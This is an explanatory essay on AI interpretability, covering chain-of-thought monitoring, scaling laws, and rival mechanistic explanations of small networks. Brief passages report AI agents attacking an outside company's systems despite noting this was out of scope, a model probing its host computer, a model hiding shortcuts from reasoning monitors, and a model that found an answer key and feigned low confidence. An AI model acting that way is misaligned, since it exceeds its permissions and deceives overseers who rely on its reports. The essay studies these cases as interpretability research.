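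In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning that does part of the computation. They repeated earlier tests in which models had concealed what influenced their answers, but made the behaviour they wanted to detect too difficult for the models without written steps. The models' written reasoning then revealed what they were doing. Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, similarly found that year that when models could use a hint only by working it out in writing, their reasoning nearly always showed that they had used it.

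These results are compatible with the low rates that Chen and colleagues found, because the hints in that study were easy to use. They also imply that a model's written reasoning has to contain some of the work behind its answer when the task is too hard for the model without written steps, whereas on an easier task the reasoning could contribute nothing to the answer. Which tasks are too hard depends on the model and will change as models learn to do more in their layers, so researchers have to measure how well each new model does without writing anything down.

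*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommends that developers read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, alongside other safety methods. It warns that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their training decisions could affect it. Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that when a small training run penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts less often but showed more signs of taking them.

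A developer who finds a plan to cheat on a test in a model's written reasoning therefore has good reason to investigate, but when a chatbot gives a tidy argument for a mortgage, the user has much less reason to conclude that nothing else influenced the recommendation.

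## "Nobody knows how these systems work"

A chatbot's account of itself is unreliable, so a user might ask the people who built it, many of whom say that nobody knows how it works. This claim is about people's knowledge, whereas the other popular explanations are about the model. To test it, we need to ask what someone would have to know for it to be false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an uncompromising version of this claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They describe today's systems as "grown, not crafted", and they answer "No" on a page of the book's website called *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* They contrast modern AI with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said what every number in the program meant and predicted, with some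 confidence, what changing it would do.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agrees that people don't know how these systems work but is more hopeful that they will find out. He writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another. He calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

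That last claim is doubtful, because people have often made useful things without understanding them. Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that the exact molecular mechanisms of many medicines are unknown. Trained networks are, however, unusual among computer programs in this respect.

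### Who thinks that somebody understands

Ruthenis argues in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* (2023) that the public would be surprised to learn that nobody knows how these systems work. On this view, people think of AI as ordinary software and assume that a programmer wrote, and therefore understands, each thing ChatGPT can do. Ruthenis thinks they would worry more if they knew this was false.

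Ruthenis admits to having no hard data. The Searchlight survey now provides some, but it supports a weaker claim. Many Americans thought that programmers wrote rules for how AI writes, but slightly more knew that it learned from text. Neither answer shows whether people think anyone understands the resulting system. Several of Ruthenis's readers also doubted that the public has any theory of how software works, since many people already treat their computers as magic.

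"Nobody knows" is a useful correction to the mistake Ruthenis describes, which some influential people have made. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, systems whose reasoning nobody can see. Yudkowsky and Soares recount the reactions. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement to the President, called the claim "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread the statement. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, also conceded that it wasn't true.

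### Black boxes and white boxes

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope seemed to argue the opposite when they called AI systems "white boxes" in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They meant that developers can read and change every number in a network, and calculate how to change the weights to make a given behaviour more likely. Nobody can do this to a human brain, so parents and teachers have to rely on rewards, punishments and good examples.

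*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* describes a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what is going on in them. Belrose and Pope don't need to deny this. Pope later explained that the white-box argument was about how well people can control a system by adjusting its weights directly, and had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), suggested that everyone stop using the terms "black box" and "white box" and agree on two facts instead. First, anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and apply gradient descent to it. Second, if the model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, finding a satisfying explanation of why it didn't output "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, if an aeroplane tended to pitch left in thin air, its designers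 could probably explain why fairly quickly.

Both sides can be right about the same model, because one uses "know" to mean having access to the numbers and the other uses it to mean being able to explain the behaviour.

The remaining disagreement is about control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI's creators can't fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them. One of Ruthenis's readers had objected to this kind of inference by pointing out that engineers can design a rocket so that its exhaust pushes it the right way, even though nobody can steer the exhaust or trace every swirl in it. Similarly, developers can make a language model good at chess by training it on chess games, without knowing how it will choose its moves.

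The comparison shows that control doesn't always require a detailed explanation, but it doesn't show that training gives enough control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding benchmark attacked an outside company's systems instead. According to Axios, one agent had written that the attack was outside the intended scope and that it should continue anyway. Investigators could read that sentence without understanding the network's weights, so better explanations aren't the only way to catch such behaviour.

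### From the code to the training

Engineers do know how the code and the arithmetic work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this but say the knowledge is at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants an explanation of the gears, not of the quantum physics they obey.

Researchers know less about why training works as well as it does. Their most useful discovery here is probably the scaling laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that a large model's average error on new text falls along a predictable curve as developers use more computing power, data or weights. For computing power, *C*, the curve is roughly

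error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are numbers that researchers measure. An early study of language models put *b* at about 0.05. At that rate, ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. If the error starts at 3.0, it falls to 2.67 with ten times the computing power and to 2.38 with a hundred times. Developers can therefore train a few small models and forecast the error of one that would cost far more.

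The forecast covers only the average error, so it doesn't show whether the larger model will plan its rhymes. No one knows why the curve has this shape, either. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but Simon and colleagues say that none can reliably predict *b* in advance for realistic models and data.

Researchers have got further with a different regularity, which the earlier network with a single weight can illustrate. Training moved *w* by 0.05 of the slope, from 0.5 to 0.9, on its way to the best value of 1.5. The slope in that example changes by 8 for each unit that *w* moves, so each step multiplies the distance from the best value by

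1 − 8 × (step size)

With a step size of 0.05 this is 0.6, and the distance shrinks. With a step size of 0.3 it is −1.4, so *w* jumps from 0.5 to 2.9, then back to −0.46, and the swings keep growing. The swings grow for any step size above 0.25, or 2/8. In general, training on a curve of this shape becomes unstable when the curvature (here 8) exceeds 2 divided by the step size.

When researchers train typical networks on all the examples at once, the curvature rises to about this limit, 2 divided by the step size, and then stays close to it. The swings stay bounded because a real network's error doesn't follow such a simple curve, and the swinging itself pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Simon and colleagues report that this explanation gives quantitative predictions of the weights' path that closely match experiments, but that nobody has a good quantitative explanation of why the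 curvature rises.

### A textbook explanation that failed

Lipton and Steinhardt's examples include batch normalisation. Researchers credited its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", or changes in the distribution of activations during training, before that explanation had been tested.

In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding such shift. They trained one image network without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added immediately after each batch normalisation step. The noise had a different average and spread every time, so the distribution of activations was less stable in the third network than in the one without batch normalisation. If the textbook explanation were right, the noise should have removed most of the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation,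 and much better than the one without.

This is the kind of intervention that Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for, applied to training instead of a trained model. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so the slope at one point remains a good guide over a longer step. Engineers had meanwhile been using the technique successfully for three years, but their success was not evidence that anyone knew why it worked.

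### Learning random labels

Another puzzle is why networks do well on examples they haven't seen. The traditional answer was that a model can do this only if it is limited in what it can fit. A straight line can't pass close to 50 points scattered at random, so if it passes close to 50 real measurements, it probably follows a trend that will hold for the next one.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that this answer doesn't work for deep networks. They took a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced all the labels with random ones. A standard network learned every random label. It got only about 10% of new photographs right, the same as guessing, because the random labels had no connection to the pictures. When they trained the same network on the true labels, it got more than 85% of new photographs right, even without the usual precautions against memorising.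 So the network could memorise the whole training set, but with real labels it also learned something that worked on new images.

Many researchers took this to mean that the existing theory of learning couldn't explain deep learning. Andrew Gordon Wilson replied in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that other flexible models behave the same way and that long-established mathematics can explain this behavior. A model that is capable of complicated solutions can still do well on new data if it is biased toward simple solutions that fit the training data.

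One such result, in simplified form, is

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((0.69*k* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *k* is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network in a code chosen before seeing the data. The guarantee fails with probability at most *δ*. Suppose *n* is 50,000, *δ* is 1%, and the network can be described in 5,000 bits (an invented figure). The square root is then 0.19, so the network's error on new photographs is at most 19 percentage points higher than on the training set.

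With random labels, no such short description is possible. Each label carries about 3.3 bits, so a network that reproduces all 50,000 needs about 166,000 bits. The square root comes to 1.07, which guarantees nothing, since an error can't exceed 100%. The same formula is therefore consistent with both of Zhang's results. The network can memorise noise, and it can also do well on new photographs if training finds a solution with a short enough description.

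This makes the success of deep networks less mysterious, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Simon and colleagues think Wilson's kind of answer is probably right in principle, but they list as an open question how to define a solution's complexity and whether networks really do minimise it.

Even a complete theory of training might not answer Byrnes's question about the apple and the banana. *Deep neural networks are not opaque* replies to Yudkowsky with a theory of how wide networks learn. A reader asked what that theory could reveal if GPT-3 gave Geneva as the capital of Switzerland. To find out whether the model had the wrong fact or was hiding the right one, someone would have to look for the algorithm it had learned.

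### What researchers know about learned algorithms

Saying that nobody knows how these systems work is close to the truth but too strong, because researchers can sometimes find which parts of a model contribute to a mistake. In late 2024, many chatbots wrongly answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, a research lab, investigated this error in a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It had already recorded which texts most activated each of the model's units and had a second AI summarise the patterns in English. When the model compared the two numbers, some of the most active units usually responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model gave the right answer.

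Yudkowsky saw the demonstration and applauded it as the first time he had seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. He added that the same mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that interpretability has produced less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, though they say they didn't calculate this figure.

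Amodei writes that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the known share at 3% at most. The estimate holds only if a model's knowledge divides into countable concepts, which the experiments on sparse autoencoders make doubtful. Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

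A researcher can also know what a feature responds to without knowing how it affects the model's behavior. In *The Story So Far*, Scott Alexander describes how Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude Mythos, one of its 2026 models, tried to break into parts of the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because the features had been contributing to something like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

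Newer tools called activation verbalisers can work without labels. Each is a second AI that researchers train to describe a model's activations in ordinary English. In Alexander's example, Mythos accidentally found the answer key during a test. The verbaliser's output was that the model was going to express low confidence because too much confidence would look suspicious, and Mythos then gave a correct answer with low confidence. Such a tool could be very useful for catching misbehaviour. But the verbaliser is itself a trained network, and Alexander warns that its descriptions can be guesses. It may help people predict what a model will do without helping them understand how the model does it.

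### Does a short explanation have to exist?

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording doubted that more research would solve this problem. They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can specify a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its millions of weights hold what it has learned about many kinds of object in varied scenes. People can understand the 100 lines, but there may be no comparably short account of the weights.

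Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a similar case against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably replace the model with something much smaller. They also quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether a picture contained a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem ages ago.

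Any summary that short would leave out most of the unusual cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that these are often the dangerous ones. The short rule in the invented loan example worked because it had only two exceptions, but a network that recognises pedestrians in fog, in costume or behind a parked van may consist largely of exceptions.

Another essay, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues that the difficulty comes from what the models have to learn. Any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent much of what people write about, so it would be hard to understand whatever its parts were made of. If so, replacing neural networks with another technology wouldn't make these systems easier to understand.

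These arguments make it very unlikely that anyone will ever explain a whole chatbot in a paragraph, but the same is true of many things that people do understand. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, but Byrnes uses it as an example of something people understand because its programmers can often explain an odd behaviour within minutes. They can do this because they divided the kernel into parts, and someone working on one part can ignore most of the others.

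A short description wouldn't necessarily help either. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In principle, its training code, the rules of chess and the starting point of its random number generator are enough to reproduce every weight. That description is much shorter than the weights, but nobody could learn why AlphaZero prefers one move to another just by reading it, without running it.

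So the length of the full explanation may matter less than whether a network divides into parts that people can study separately. Simon and colleagues list the assumption that it does among those that interpretability researchers rely on but nobody has yet made mathematically rigorous. The evidence is mixed. The units that Transluce suppressed were separate enough from the rest that suppressing them corrected an answer. But in 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task, and the parts they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that other parts must have been involved. Experts can disagree even about networks small enough to study completely.

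### Complexity and opacity

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient throughout training, and few other scientists can measure their subject so thoroughly. Physicists have the ideal gas law even though they can't follow every particle in a gas.

They propose a theory called learning mechanics and set seven requirements for it:

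| The theory should be | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fundamental | It starts from a basic description of how networks train |
| Mathematical | It makes exact statements about quantities |
| Predictive | Simple, repeatable experiments can check it |
| Comprehensive | It covers training, activations and final weights together |
| Intuitive | It gives simple insight |
| Useful | Engineers can build on it |
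| Humble | It states where it stops working |

A comprehensive theory can leave out details, and it would be useless if it were as detailed as the network it describes. Parts of the theory are already useful. For example, developers can find a good step size on a small model and use nearly the same one on a much larger model, if they scale the network's other settings according to the theory.

Critics reply that researchers have sought such a theory for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues answer that some of the regularities worth explaining appeared only in the larger models of the last few years, and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. These points give researchers a reason to keep looking, but they aren't evidence that a theory of deep learning as a whole exists.

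Simon and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and Hiscott less than it seems. Both groups favour studying large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do, over tracking every part. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics would be too low-level to explain by itself what a model's activations mean, and leave that to mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott would spend less on research into circuits and more on research into patterns spread across many units, which researchers can already use to change a model's behaviour.

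Google DeepMind's interpretability team has taken a third approach, the pragmatic one described earlier, and no longer tries to explain whole models. Robert Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, suggested that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, would help people "muddle through" when combined with other safety methods. The team still looks inside models, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind released what Axios calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far.

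Amodei's essay predicts a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most problems in models by 2027. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's safety methods, wrote that checking models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques. A hospital MRI can show that something is wrong in a patient's brain but not how the patient does arithmetic. A working scanner for AI could likewise detect problems without explaining how a model works, so it would not make the popular warning false.

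The public warning could be more precise. Byrnes objected to Ruthenis's wording because nobody tells the public "we have no idea how most medicines work", even though that is true in one sense. A reader of the same post proposed "AIs are trained, not designed", which corrects the belief that a programmer knows everything about the system without suggesting that researchers have learned nothing. A longer warning could add that engineers know how they trained the model and have worked out how it does a few things, but can't yet explain most of its answers.

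## Rival explanations of the same small network

Chatbots may be too large for anyone to explain completely, so some researchers study small networks trained on tasks with exact rules. They run each network on every possible input and inspect every weight. Even so, they have published conflicting explanations of networks trained on the same task in the same way.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, one of the field's best-known successes. In this kind of addition, only the remainder after dividing by 113 counts, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

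Their network was a transformer, the usual design for language models, with one layer of attention and 512 units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but got the rest wrong. Its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number *a* on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and school trigonometry gives the result:

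cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

So the network can find the point for the sum by multiplying and adding coordinates it already has. It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)

For each candidate *c*, the values of cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed, so the weights can store them, and this last step is an ordinary weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when *c* is the right answer. For 10 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the candidate 3 scores 1, its neighbour 4 scores 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

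With 113 positions on the circle, a neighbour of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number after it about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Replacing the activations of 433 units with values from simple trigonometric formulas didn't change the accuracy. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others cut its already tiny error by 70%. The explanation also helped explain the sudden jump in accuracy. By measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, they found that the circular method had developed gradually over thousands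 of passes while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped when training removed those memorised answers.

Few explanations of any network have met Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards as well as this one. It is short, it held up under interventions on the network's internal steps, and it accounted for something it was not designed to explain.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock and argued that a slightly different network uses another method. They trained two networks on addition modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, which can multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. In the second, they fixed the attention so that it could only average the two sets of coordinates.

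The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. Its coordinates are

½(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)

½(sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)

All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the difference between the numbers determines how far the midpoint is from the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 2, 12 + 3 and 10 + 5 all make 3. The first two midpoints lie towards half past one, and the third lies on the same line but across the centre, towards half past seven. To get the answer, the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. Treating opposite slices alike requires an absolute value, which simple units can compute easily.

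The two methods give a candidate *c* different scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle, and is zero when they are on opposite sides. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. A network using this method on one circle therefore couldn't distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10.

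Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by restricting the network with fixed attention to a single circle. It got only 32.8% of sums right, and it failed at particular distances between the two numbers. Using three circles raised its accuracy to 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention did not have these failures. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like decent support for the clock formula.

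### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two kinds of network work differently. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues published and examined the totals that the units compute before replacing negative values with zero. If the clock explanation were right, the totals for each frequency should form a circle in the network with ordinary attention. Instead, they formed a filled disc in both networks, as they would if both added points in the way the pizza explanation describes. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but that training does not produce it. If they are right, part of Nanda and colleagues' explanation also needs revising.

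But a shared shape at one stage doesn't prove that two networks are the same throughout. Zhong and colleagues had also measured how similarly the output responds to a small change in the first number's coordinates and to the same change in the second's. The similarity was 99% in one of their example networks and 33% in the other.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) unites the clock and pizza accounts under one more abstract algorithm. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. A network can't use exact remainders for a prime like 59, which has no smaller factors, but it can do something similar. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates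 that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, much as programmers can write one search algorithm with different data structures.

An account this broad might fit any network. But McCracken and colleagues derived a prediction from it, that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and their networks matched it. Whether there is one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail an "algorithm" includes, which Marr's levels don't specify.

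The choice of mathematical tool can also determine whether a network seems to have an explanation. Researchers had found that networks trained on *multiplication* modulo a prime use nearly every frequency, and concluded that these networks use a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the analysis, which used frequencies suited to addition. Writing each nonzero number as a power of the same base turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. When the analysis uses frequencies suited to these exponents, the network's method again turns out to be a tidy clock.

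### Combining shuffles

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group operation, and so is combining shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Several teams trained small networks to predict that single shuffle from the other two.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks do this by multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the product by the matrix that would undo the candidate and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when the candidate is the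 combined shuffle, because the two matrices cancel out. The circular method for modular addition is a special case where the matrices represent rotations.

The evidence from Chughtai and colleagues looked strong. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. They could recover the matrix for the combined shuffle almost exactly from the activations. When they removed the activation patterns for the main family's matrix products, the network did worse than guessing. Networks that started from different random weights learned different families of matrices, which the researchers interpreted as variation within a single algorithm.

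Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Each unit adds two numbers, one from each shuffle, and they noticed that these numbers took only a few distinct values. The value depended on which coset the shuffle belonged to. A coset is a set of related shuffles, such as all the shuffles that move card 1 to place 5.

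Suppose a unit helps determine whether card 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some place, and the second shuffle moves whichever card is in some place to place 5. Card 1 ends up in place 5 only if those two places are the same. The unit can give each place a number, say 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtract the number for the second shuffle's place from the number for the first's. If the result is zero, card 1 is in place 5. If it is positive, the unit becomes active, and card 1 is somewhere else. Another unit with the signs reversed becomes active when the result is negative. Five cards and five places make 25 pairs, and checking every pair this way identifies the combined shuffle.

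Stander and colleagues derived predictions from this account and tested them on 128 networks:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the stored numbers for the first and second shuffles | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the numbers for one shuffle | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both | 100% |
| Make units respond to negative totals as well as positive ones | 100% |

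The last change reduced the network's error. This would be expected if a total of zero means "yes" and any other total means "no", but the matrix account does not predict it. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case with single numbers. They also explained why the output scores had matched the matrix account. Counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives numbers that correlate with the diagonal totals. Nanda, who had co-written the matrix account, told them not to hold back for fear of causing offence.

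Then *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reported that the matrices do matter, but that they act on a small set of learned points, which both teams had missed. For shuffles of four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle turns or reflects it so that its corners change places. A unit's inputs take only a few values because there are only a few corners, and this also explains the cosets.

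Both earlier teams had removed the parts they thought important and seen the network fail. But they had identified much the same parts and disagreed about what those parts compute, so removing them could not show which explanation, if either, was right.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues also wanted to score the rival accounts without relying on intuition. They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method rests on the idea that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input.

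The proof comes from a computer program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can make it weak but not wrong. A verifier that always returned 0% would be correct but useless. One that ran the network on all 14,400 pairs of five-card shuffles would find the exact accuracy, but this requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should let the verifier guarantee a high accuracy with less computing than running every pair.

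The verifier first uses the explanation to build an idealised network, which works exactly as the explanation claims. Next it calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer in the idealised network. The symmetry of Wu and colleagues' account saves work at this step, because one calculation can stand for many pairs of shuffles. The verifier then works out the largest possible difference between the real network's scores and the idealised network's scores.

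Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a score of 10 and the best wrong answer 6. If no score in the real network can differ from these by more than 1.5, the right answer gets at least 8.5 and the wrong one at most 7.5, so the real network must be right. If scores could differ by 2.5, the wrong answer might win, and the verifier can't count that input as correct. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs it can count as correct.

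Using their own explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles, but not for the rest. Their verifier ran three times as fast as trying every input. They got no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. This is good evidence that their explanation captures more of what these networks do. It is less decisive against the earlier ones, because Wu and colleagues turned those into verifiers themselves while proposing a rival, and someone else might find a better way to do it.

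Gross and colleagues' original experiment shows why the method is hard to extend. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by paying far more attention to larger numbers and copying whichever number gets the most. The more of this explanation a proof used, the shorter it was, but the guarantee became weaker:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, roughly |
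|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves small irregularities in the weights unexplained. These irregularities look like noise and hardly affect the network in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. In a network with many layers, those worst cases would compound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless recommend compact proofs as a measure of both accuracy and simplicity, which their formula for explanations trades off against each other.

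### How language models add

A large language model learns addition alongside many other tasks, so its method might be less tidy than that of a network trained only to add. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three mid-sized models, including Llama 3.1 8B, represent a number as a point on a helix. The helix combines several circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, with a straight line that tracks the number's size. They argued that the models use a version of the clock method, combining the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum.

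Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had studied much the same models the year before and found no such algorithm. They described a "bag of heuristics", in which each unit responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit, and raises the probability of answers that fit. No single unit solves the problem, but enough of them together usually produce the right answer.

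Both teams supported their accounts with interventions, and the accounts may be partly compatible. A unit that responds to every number ending in 5 is a heuristic under one account and, under the other, a detector for a position on the circle that repeats every 10. The two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59 would fit either account. The accounts differ more in their predictions. A single algorithm should work equally well for all numbers in its range, whereas a bag of heuristics should fail for groups of numbers to which too few heuristics apply.

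### A network with 45,543 explanations

In these disputes, each team proposed one or two explanations and looked for evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues instead took a network small enough to list the possible explanations and count how many pass the field's usual tests (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes.

Their first network computes XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. A program could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both methods give the same results, so the question is which steps the network takes and where in the network they happen.

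Researchers usually look for an explanation of a network in one of two ways. Some first look for a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the XOR network and found 85 that were perfectly accurate. For each one, they listed every way to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

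Other researchers begin with an algorithm and search the network for it. To test a match, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms by hand. Both passed this demanding test perfectly, and between them they matched the network in 159 different ways.

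The totals partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues count. They treat two explanations as conflicting even if the only difference is which units carry out the same algorithm, and many of the 45,543 may differ by a single gate. But they left out trivial variations, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1, and didn't consider gates spread over several units, which would have raised the totals.

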